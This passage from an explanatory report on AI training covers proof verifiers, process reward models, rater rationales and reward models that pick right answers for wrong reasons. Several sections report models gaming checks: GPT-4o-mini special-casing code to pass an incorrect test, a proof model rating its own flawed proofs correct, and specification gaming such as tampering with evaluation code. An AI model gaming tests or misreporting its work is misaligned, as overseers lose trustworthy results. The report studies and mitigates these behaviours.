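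Shao and colleagues trained a verifier, a language model that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score. Experts had given each proof in a set a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps, or 0 if it had fatal errors. If an expert gave the score $s$ and the verifier gave $s'$, the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could report a nonexistent flaw in a bad proof and still earn the full reward for giving the right score. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to rate whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model supplied both ratings, so the improvement partly reflects the verifier's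 training to raise them.

The researchers then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs. When that model wrote and graded a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws, so they also rewarded it for assessing its own work honestly. Using a lot of computing power to search for and check proofs, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the final proofs.

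### Honest solutions with suspect reasoning

A 2025 experiment known for its "perfect labels" tested whether bad reasoning could spread through training even when every solution was honest. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with their test cases, one of which was incorrect. The model could pass the incorrect test only by hacking, which here meant writing code that treated the test's input as a special case.

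The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. They then removed the instruction that encouraged hacking from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions, including the reasoning that came before the code.

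On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell.

The reasoning in the training data is a likely explanation. One problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but one test incorrectly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the test, then wrote the correct function. Of the reasoning passages that led to honest solutions, 50% mentioned the test cases and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on these passages may have taught the model to think about passing tests, which sometimes led to a hack in later problems.

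The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in all three models, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Critics suggested several other explanations, including that some hacks had slipped through the filter. The researchers replied that they had read many of the 146 training examples and removed two or three hacks that the language model had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where identifying a hack required no judgement.

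Another possibility was that filtering had removed the problems that were easiest to hack, leaving reasoning that discussed hacking only where it was impractical. Sampling ten solutions per problem makes this less likely, because even a problem that is easy to hack will often yield an honest solution.

Critics also pointed out that developers already use a similar technique deliberately, generating responses with a special prompt and then training on them without it so that the model behaves as if the prompt were still there. On this view, the only surprise is that the effect remains after every hack is removed. A model can also pick up traits from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text doesn't seem to express them. This may explain some of the effect in GPT-4o-mini, but not the results on the other models.

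A direct test would be to train on the code alone, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it. They had confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they said the effect was almost certainly not why the leading models of the time hacked.

The experiment also trained the policy directly, without a reward model. The policy learned from text that contained the suspect reasoning, whereas a scalar reward model never receives the rater's reasons. The result therefore shows that a policy can learn bad reasoning that comes with good outcomes, but it doesn't show that a reward model can learn a rater's bad reason from a preference label.

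Developers can also use the prompt swap to reduce bad behaviour. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, researchers generated responses with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those responses as if the prompts had permitted it. The model learned to behave well even when its instructions allowed misbehaviour. The method reduced special-casing, sycophancy, tampering with evaluation code, and pursuing high evaluation scores at the expense of response quality.

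### What step labels cost

If reasoning can affect a policy in this way, developers have a reason to grade it, but good step labels are hard to get. Even doctoral-level annotators hesitated over the ProcessBench problems until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Yeadon and colleagues had the resources for expert annotation of only 174 of their 237 solutions. They also had two AI models debate the location of each error. When the human and AI labels both marked an error, they matched on the step only 51% of the time.

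A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step. In one version, the step counts as correct if any of eight attempts reaches the right answer. This brings back the problem of lucky answers. If a step is wrong but each attempt has a 10% chance of recovering, the step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that each attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, the step has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong.

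*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on labels from different sources. The paper scored each model out of 100 on how well it located errors on ProcessBench, balancing performance on flawed and flawless solutions. It also measured how often the solution each model picked from eight had the right final answer.

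| Source of step labels | Training examples | Locating errors | Picking a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Finishing the solution from each step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Of the three models, the one trained on human labels was the best at finding bad steps and, by a small margin, the worst at picking right answers. A developer who tested only final answers would choose the labels that were least useful for finding bad steps. None of the models beat a simple majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

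Several existing process reward models seemed to be grading mainly the answer. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Zhang and colleagues improved on these models by keeping only examples where the language model's judgement and the repeated attempts agreed on where the error was. Their larger model still caught only 58.1% of flawed solutions with correct answers, averaged across the four ProcessBench datasets.

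*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that a model trained on automatically inferred step labels was very poor at locating errors, and that large-scale step annotation still gave the best overall results.

Step graders can also be right for the wrong reason. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. It did not clearly help on the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a flawed step, where the estimated change was −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3).

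The researchers then gave seven of the models false reference answers. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although the reference labels listed no error there.

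A grader can therefore see that a solution's answer doesn't match the reference, correctly report an error, and still blame the wrong step. Uesato et al. and Zheng et al. also showed reference solutions to their human annotators, which could sway them in a similar way.

Training against a process reward model can also teach a policy to write steps that merely look right. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit a reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes replacing the learned grader with program checks where possible. These checks are harder to fool but only work on steps that a program can test.

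Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision when the result can be checked reliably and completely, and process supervision otherwise. They expect the choice to matter more outside mathematics. Manipulating a user can raise a satisfaction rating, whereas a false step in maths usually makes the answer worse.

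## Asking raters to write down their reasons

Preference labels have no written steps to grade, but developers can ask raters for their reasons. A rater who knows she must explain her choice may choose more carefully, which improves the verdict even if nobody reads the explanation. Developers may also learn something from her explanation that they couldn't learn from the verdict, for example that she never looked up the boiling point.

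Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose the Everest rater has to back her choice with a fact. She may look up the temperature, start choosing by accuracy, and write only "A is right". Or she may keep choosing by length and write "more detailed", which doesn't improve her verdicts but alerts developers to her habit.

### Quoting a passage as evidence

The clearest evidence that asking raters for reasons improves their judgements comes from web search, where people judge whether a page is relevant to a query. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, support each judgement by copying two or three sentences from the page. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analysed the experiment in more detail in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*.

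The researchers collected five judgements of each of 700 pages under three designs. In the first, workers gave only a verdict. In the second, they also copied an excerpt. In the third, one worker gave a verdict and an excerpt, and four reviewers then confirmed or changed the verdict. Experts labelled 54% of the pages as relevant, and the table shows how often the results matched their labels.

| Design | Smallest number of workers | Five workers, majority vote |
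|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65% (one worker) | 84% |
| Verdict and excerpt | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Verdict and excerpt, then review | 85% (one worker, one reviewer) | 96% |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the second row, so the 15-point gain for a single worker came only from asking for an excerpt. One verdict with an excerpt was almost as accurate as a majority vote of five verdicts without excerpts.

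Kutlu and colleagues suggest that finding a believable excerpt for a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the job honestly, and that workers may have feared that their work would be checked, but they didn't ask the workers about this. The workers also chose which tasks to accept, and since both tasks paid five cents, some may have avoided the one that looked slower. Newcomers and experienced workers both did better when they had to supply excerpts, so a difference in experience doesn't explain the gain, though a difference in how careful the workers were could.

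Asking for an excerpt added little time once workers had practice. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without, although the excerpt task took them longer at first. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues (2007), trusted annotators took twice as long to label film reviews when they also marked the phrases that supported their label.

It is less certain whether the excerpts themselves carried useful information. When the researchers discarded verdicts whose excerpts overlapped little with those of other workers, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 92% to 96%. But *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) reports that a similar filter lowered accuracy in a larger follow-up with roughly 25,000 judgements.

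The reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. However, no group of reviewers saw the verdict without the excerpt, so a second look at the page alone might have helped just as much.

Asking raters to copy an excerpt works well when the evidence is in one place, but badly when they need to show that something is missing. No single passage can prove that a whole page is irrelevant, and some workers typed "N/A" in such cases. A rater who rejects an AI response because it leaves out a safety warning would have the same difficulty.

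Free-text reasons avoid that problem, but their results are weaker. In an image-labelling experiment that Kutlu and colleagues review, asking for written justifications did not by itself raise accuracy. They also describe a study by Drapeau and colleagues (2016) in which workers justified their answers, then reconsidered them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same money on more labels improved it more.

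### How the HelpSteer annotators explained their choices

Two public datasets from the chip company NVIDIA contain free-text reasons for preferences between AI responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released the first in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They believed no earlier open, general-purpose preference dataset had included reasons written by people. Annotators from the data company Scale AI rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one, said how much better it was, and justified their choice.

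Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected a much larger set of 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions justified their choices, each in one or two sentences of about 10 to 50 English words in total. Judging science questions required a relevant degree, and judging code required experience as a software engineer. The instructions encouraged annotators to check claims online but prohibited help from language models. Other researchers have since used the written reasons to build tests of reward models.

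In both projects, three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. In the 2024 dataset, this raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Then removing pairs with an average score near zero raised it further to 0.878. Agreement in the 2025 dataset was 0.890 after filtering.

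These figures measure agreement on verdicts, which is also what the filter selects for. Three annotators could call a response "slightly better" for unrelated reasons and still count as a perfect match. Every annotator in both projects had to give reasons, so we can't tell from the datasets whether writing them down changed anyone's choice.

Raters are unlikely to write down some of the influences on their choices. In the 2024 dataset, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last. Annotators influenced by reading order would be unlikely to give it as a reason, just as none of the people choosing stockings mentioned position.

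Typing a short reason takes much less time than reading the conversation and responses. In the general-purpose part of the 2025 dataset, these together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Typing 10 to 50 words at 40 words a minute takes 15 to 75 seconds. That would add 6% to 31% to the reading time, not counting any extra time for thinking or checking.

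### When explaining makes judgements worse

Asking people for reasons can also make their choices worse. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, some rated every attribute of every course, and the rest did neither. The choices of the first two groups matched expert opinion less well than those of the third.

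Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons can lead people to notice, and then choose by, criteria that don't matter much. If so, asking raters for reasons could make them rely more on surface cues. Saying that a poem has four neat stanzas is easier than saying why it is moving, and a rater who has just written about stanzas may start choosing by them. When people rated every attribute instead, the options seemed more alike to them.

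But a changed preference isn't always a worse one. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that preferences formed after thinking about reasons might be better informed, although they suspect that people often choose well without doing so. The jam result probably applies best to AI responses that raters judge by taste, such as stories and poems. For questions with checkable answers, the search experiment is the closer comparison, because looking for evidence leads raters to what makes an answer right or wrong.

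Psychologists have also studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. People under process accountability answer for how they reached a judgement, while those under outcome accountability answer only for whether it was right. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the conditions under which accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. Tetlock later said in an interview with Beck (2017) that only quite specialised forms of accountability lead people to think more self-critically.

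The type of task seems to matter. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people judged items from several features. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each feature counted separately, but not when the features interacted. Comparing AI responses often involves interactions; for example, extra detail improves a correct explanation but makes a wrong one more misleading.

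Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found that explaining judgements did not help in either kind of task. Participants estimated how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length and spots. After 20 randomly chosen practice judgements out of 250, one group had to explain the estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. In experiments with 144 and 110 people, explaining did not change accuracy or how people reached their estimates. It only lowered their confidence in the judgements they had to explain.

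This is similar to a developer asking raters to explain a random 8% of their choices. The comparison is imperfect because participants were told the correct value after every practice judgement, and raters rarely get such feedback. Participants may have learned from it most of what they could have learned by explaining their judgements.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), measured both effects of asking for reasons. In it, 1,850 people spent ten months forecasting events such as missile tests and the spread of Ebola. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, or both. The table gives the error of each group's averaged forecasts, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

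| What forecasters answered for | Average error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Reasoning | 0.330 |

People held accountable for their reasoning made the least accurate forecasts, but their explanations helped others more than explanations by people held accountable only for accuracy. The researchers measured this by showing the explanations to a separate group and tracking whether those readers changed their own forecasts and became more accurate. A rating project that holds raters accountable for their reasoning could likewise get more informative reasons but less accurate verdicts.

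Unlike the forecasters, developers can't wait for events to reveal the right answer, but they can score raters on hidden test pairs where they already know which AI response is better. Some of these need to be conflict pairs, or the test won't catch raters who choose by length.

Accountability can also teach people to say what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. A rater whose reviewer always approves of "follows the instructions" may learn to write that regardless of her actual reason.

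### Free text, highlights, checklists and ratings

Developers can ask for reasons in several forms, and each makes some mistakes easier to see than others. The table applies four of these forms to the Everest pair. The entries are inferences from how each form works, because the experiments above did not compare the forms on AI responses.

| Form | Mistake it could expose | How to satisfy it without judging better |
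|---|---|---|
| Free text | A misreading, such as "B says 10 °C" | Write something that suits any winner, such as "clearer and more accurate" |
| Highlighted passages | Overlooking the key claim, if the rater marks A's introduction and not its temperature | Mark whatever looks important |
| Checklist | Skipping a step, such as looking up the answer | Tick every box |
| Rating of each feature | Choosing by length, if A gets more marks for detail but no more for accuracy | Give the favourite higher marks for everything |

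Of these, only free text can reveal a cue the developers had not thought of, but it is also the hardest to check. Kutlu and colleagues cite an early crowdsourcing study in which requiring comments led many workers to submit unhelpful text. In Wu's swap experiment, more than a third of the justifications would have suited almost any response.

A program can verify that a highlighted passage appears in the response and compare it with the passages other raters chose. But a highlight only shows where the rater looked. Someone who misread 100 °C as 10 °C would highlight the same words as someone who read it correctly. A rater who chose by length would have to highlight words that weren't the reason for her choice.

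Checklists work best for reasons that developers can list in advance. Kutlu and colleagues describe an Arabic search project that asked raters for excerpts from pages they judged relevant. For irrelevant pages, raters chose a reason from a list, or wrote their own if none fit. Developers could also ask for the web address of the source a rater consulted, which would be harder to fake than a tick in a box marked "I checked the facts".

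Separate ratings for each feature can show that a rater saw no difference in accuracy, but only if she judges each feature independently. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference. Careful ratings may have guided the choice, or one overall impression may have produced both. Hosking and colleagues found signs of such an impression when raters marked off-topic responses as less factual. The helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also missed some of what mattered to annotators, who still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings.

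The effect also depends on when raters write their reasons. A reason written before the verdict can change it, for better or worse. It could expose a rater who lists three errors in response A and then picks A. But she could also choose silently first and then write a case for her favourite. A reason written afterwards can't affect a final verdict, unless the rater expected to be asked for a reason, and she may invent it to fit the verdict. It can still expose a false belief if she repeats the belief in her explanation.

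Reasons written after the verdict can be some evidence of how someone reached it. Beauvais (2024) reports three studies in which people solved reasoning problems, sometimes under time pressure, and then justified their answers with no time limit. In two of the studies, people who answered correctly gave sound justifications more often when they had answered without time pressure. Raters who earn a fixed fee per pair have a reason to hurry, and a run of weak explanations could be a sign that they are rushing.

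A developer can use two comparisons to test whether a particular way of asking for reasons changes raters' accuracy and whether the reasons help reviewers correct mistakes. In the first, some raters give reasons with their verdicts and others give only verdicts on the same pairs, including conflict pairs with known answers. Any difference in accuracy comes from asking for reasons. In the second, one group of reviewers sees the verdicts with the reasons and another sees only the verdicts. If the first group corrects more mistakes, the reasons contain information that the verdicts don't.

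### Settling cases by their reasons

Reasons are most obviously useful when they contradict the verdict. In the search experiment, one worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, then quoted a passage saying that the dogs listed there needed new homes. The reviewer concluded that the page was relevant. With only the verdict, the reviewer would have had to judge the page from scratch.

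Written reasons can also keep a correct minority score from being discarded. Suppose four annotators score a pair of AI responses 1, 1, 2 and −3. The HelpSteer filter would keep the first three scores and record that the second response is slightly better. If the fourth annotator wrote that the second response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, someone should check the dose before discarding her score, because the other three may have missed the error.

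When raters agree, nothing prompts anyone to look at their reasons, so developers have to compare those reasons deliberately. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. Response A handles every list correctly and includes comments explaining the code. Response B has no comments and returns 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, instead of 2.5. Two raters choose A. The first writes, "B is wrong when the list has an even length." The second writes, "A has helpful comments."

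An adjudicator can run both functions on the list and confirm the first rater's reason. The second rater's reason is also true, and it is legitimate because the instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments. Both labels are correct and should stay in the dataset, but the adjudicator doesn't know whether the second rater noticed the mistake in B.

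The adjudicator can find out by making a new pair in which the two reasons lead to different choices. They remove the comments from the correct function and add equally good ones to the faulty function. A rater who cares most about correctness will still choose the correct function, while one who goes by comments will choose the faulty one. Comparing two correct functions, one with comments and one without, would be a poor test because both raters could sensibly prefer the commented one.

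If the second rater picks the faulty function, she may have missed the mistake or may think comments matter more. The adjudicator can show her what each function returns for the four numbers and ask again. If she changes her mind, raters need a way to run the code. If she doesn't, they need clearer instructions about what matters most.

If she picks the correct function, she may have seen the mistake all along and mentioned only the comments, or she may have guessed. A rater guessing at random has a 50% chance of passing one such test and about a 3% chance of passing five. The five pairs should contain different mistakes and be mixed in with ordinary work, so that she doesn't learn to distrust commented code. Once the adjudicator has verified their labels, the pairs can also serve as conflict pairs for training the reward model.

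## Reward models that pick the right response and give the wrong reason

An adjudicator had to build new pairs and test one rater on them to find out why she preferred a piece of code. Generative reward models, by contrast, write a rationale for every verdict, so developers can compare thousands of rationales with the reasons people gave for the same pairs. Three research teams made this comparison in early 2026, mainly using the written reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. All three found many correct verdicts whose rationales didn't match the reference reasons. Their figures can't be combined because the teams defined a match differently.

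### Counting the human reasons that a model recovers

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the dataset, with 250 each from general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 rewrote the annotators' comments on each pair as a list of separate points, dropping duplicates and vague remarks. Each pair in the final set has three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

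The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model matches these reasons to the human ones and scores each match from 0 (missed, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence). Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit several times.

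If $S_k$ is the highest total score that such a matching can give on pair $k$, and $H_k$ is the number of human reasons, then the rationale consistency over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

In the advertising example, the expert made four points. Response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the 100-character limit, and response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. o3 made all of these points except the one about hashtags, so it scored 0.75. o3-mini scored 0. It mentioned the limit only to praise B for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and never checked the length of A's advertisements.

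A vague match earns partial credit. In one pair, the annotators complained that a story gave a dragon the same name as a human character, Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash's output mentioned only that the story had a "Hinata dragon", which earned 0.25. The output missed the other two human reasons, so its score for the pair was 0.25/3, or about 0.08.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Over the whole set, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

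The researchers call this gap "deceptive alignment", which is confusing because the term normally describes a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. Praising emoji isn't evidence of such a plan, since a model can give poor reasons without intending to deceive.

### Counting right verdicts with flawed reasons

Rationale consistency is an average over all pairs, including those where the verdict is wrong. Spurious correctness, the measure from Lai and colleagues, covers only the right verdicts. Let $\hat{l}_i$ be the judge's verdict on pair $i$, $l_i$ the stored label, and $v_i$ a mark of 1 if the rationale passes a check and 0 if it fails. Then

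$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i]}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and a sound rationale, so it equals the accuracy multiplied by one minus the spurious correctness.

Gemini 3 Pro checks the judge's rationale against a reference rationale. It picks out the factors that decided the verdict in the reference and looks for them in the judge's rationale. If the reference cites a mathematical error and the judge cites poor tone, the judge's rationale fails. It also fails if the reference names a specific problem and the judge offers only a vague remark such as "A is more detailed than B".

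Lai and colleagues applied the measure to HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference (PPE), a third set of preference labels. The table shows eight of the models they tested, all from 2025.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
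| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

On HelpSteer3, these judges' accuracy varies by only seven percentage points, while their spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. More capable models generally did better. Lai and colleagues also report that models gave better reasons when they reasoned at length before answering. That was true of GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2's spurious correctness was higher with thinking mode (29.5%) than without it (24.9%).

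In their paper on natural language feedback, the third team, Wang and colleagues, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract and compare the core arguments in human and model critiques. On HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a seven-billion-parameter judge.

The same team found such mismatches extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, as the lucky-answer formula would predict. But the ProcessBench annotators had found flawed steps in almost a fifth of solutions with correct final answers to similar problems. Those annotators searched each solution for errors, whereas Gemini compared it with a reference solution and may have accepted solutions with small errors. The two studies also used different models.

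Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues put its spurious correctness at 12.4%, less than half the 26.1% that the other team found. Both teams started from the same annotators' comments, but they built their references and checked for matches in different ways. A figure such as "26% of right verdicts have flawed reasons" therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

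### What happens to reasons when training rewards only verdicts

Comparing a judge with itself before and after training avoids some of this difficulty, because the test stays the same. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency, roughly the share of human reasons the judge recovers, from 0.25 to 0.21 on the HelpSteer3 pairs. On the 207 creative-writing pairs, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

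During training, the judge earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts as another model that the researchers also rewarded for its reasons, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to check each reason for seven kinds of flaw. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, increased the most after training, from 18% to 62% of reasons. Comments on style alone and claims that nobody could check against the responses also became more common. Before training, most reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. Afterwards, more of them resembled "the code has a logical error" or "Response B is more detailed".

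Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in vocabulary in their paper on natural language feedback. A judge trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while one that also learned from human critiques used 4,436. The first judge relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Because both judges were trained, the comparison doesn't show whether training only on verdicts narrowed the vocabulary or human critiques widened it.

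The drift may occur because checking evidence takes effort and adds little to the reward, so the judge learns to skip it. Chen and colleagues describe a more worrying process, which they call rationale drift. In their account, the judge learns that length or formatting predicts the label, chooses a response on that basis, and then generates plausible criteria to justify the choice.

Alternatively, the judge may still compare the responses carefully and have only become worse at explaining its verdicts. Many generative reward models reason at length before they write a short critique, and the paper on natural language feedback grades only the critique. Training on verdicts only weakly rewards a good critique, so the critiques could get worse while the reasoning before them stays sound. Steady accuracy is compatible with all three explanations.

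The decline also doesn't happen every time. Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen models on verdicts alone and measured them before and after.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Spurious correctness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | PPE | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% |
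| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | PPE | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% |

The larger model's reasons clearly got worse on all three datasets, while the smaller model's barely changed. The larger model's few extra right verdicts can't explain this decline. On HelpSteer3, its fidelity score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, so it must have stopped giving sound reasons on some pairs it had previously handled well. The smaller model's fidelity score rose on RewardBench 2, from 62.4% to 66.1%.

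Sun and colleagues found no decline in a related test. They trained a judge without pairs that contrast good and bad reasons for the same correct verdict, and its score for matching human reasons rose slightly, from 0.206 to 0.221. This is weaker evidence about training on verdicts alone, because they still chose the remaining examples partly for the quality of their reasons. They also used a different training method and a score that depends on the order of the reasons. The studies show that training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse, but they don't show when this happens.

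### Two judges with similar accuracy

A policy receives the judge's verdicts but not its reasons. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the judge compared each response from the policy, Qwen3-8B, with another model's response to the same prompt. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 if not, with a penalty for excessive length. A bad reason could therefore harm the policy only by leading to a bad verdict.

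Those bad verdicts may not show up in a benchmark. In the example of the disastrous presentation, the judge preferred the sympathetic response because it had a bulleted list. If sympathetic responses in the benchmark usually have lists, the judge will score well. But once a policy starts adding lists to unsympathetic responses, the judge will reward those too.

To test this, Lai and colleagues trained one policy with RRM-32B as the judge and another with Qwen3-14B. The two judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of the three datasets. But on HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap was at least as wide on PPE.

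Both policies earned steadily more reward during training, but only one improved its average score across tests of science and mathematics, coding, following instructions and general tasks. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the average rose because gains on the general tasks outweighed small declines on the other tests. With RRM-32B, the average fell sharply. Judges with similar accuracy on a benchmark can therefore produce different results in training.

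Lai and colleagues go further and say that high spurious correctness directly drives the decline. Comparing two judges can't establish that, because the judges differ in many other ways. RRM-32B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B and was specially trained as a judge. Qwen3-14B comes from the same model family as the policy, so it may have been better at judging that policy's writing. Any of these differences could have affected the verdicts that mattered during training.

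The researchers also compared the benchmark scores of seven judges (these two, Qwen3-8B and four they had trained themselves) with the average performance of the policy each judge trained. The fidelity score predicted policy performance very well and accuracy predicted it poorly, as the first two columns of correlations show. The last two columns show the correlations without RRM-32B, recalculated from the published scores of the other six judges.

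| Dataset | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity score, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of accuracy's apparent failure to predict the results comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, accuracy predicts them much better, and the fidelity score's advantage shrinks considerably. The fidelity score still does better on all three datasets, but six judges built from two closely related models are a small sample.

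A fairer test would change a judge's reasons while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The closest case here is Qwen3-14B before and after outcome-only training. Its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, while the average score of the policy trained with it went from 59.1 to 59.4. That difference is too small to show an improvement, but it gives no sign of harm either. However, the two judges that the researchers had trained to give better reasons produced the two best policies. The evidence so far suggests that poor reasons can be a warning about a judge, but it doesn't show how much harm they do.

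### Problems with the reference rationales

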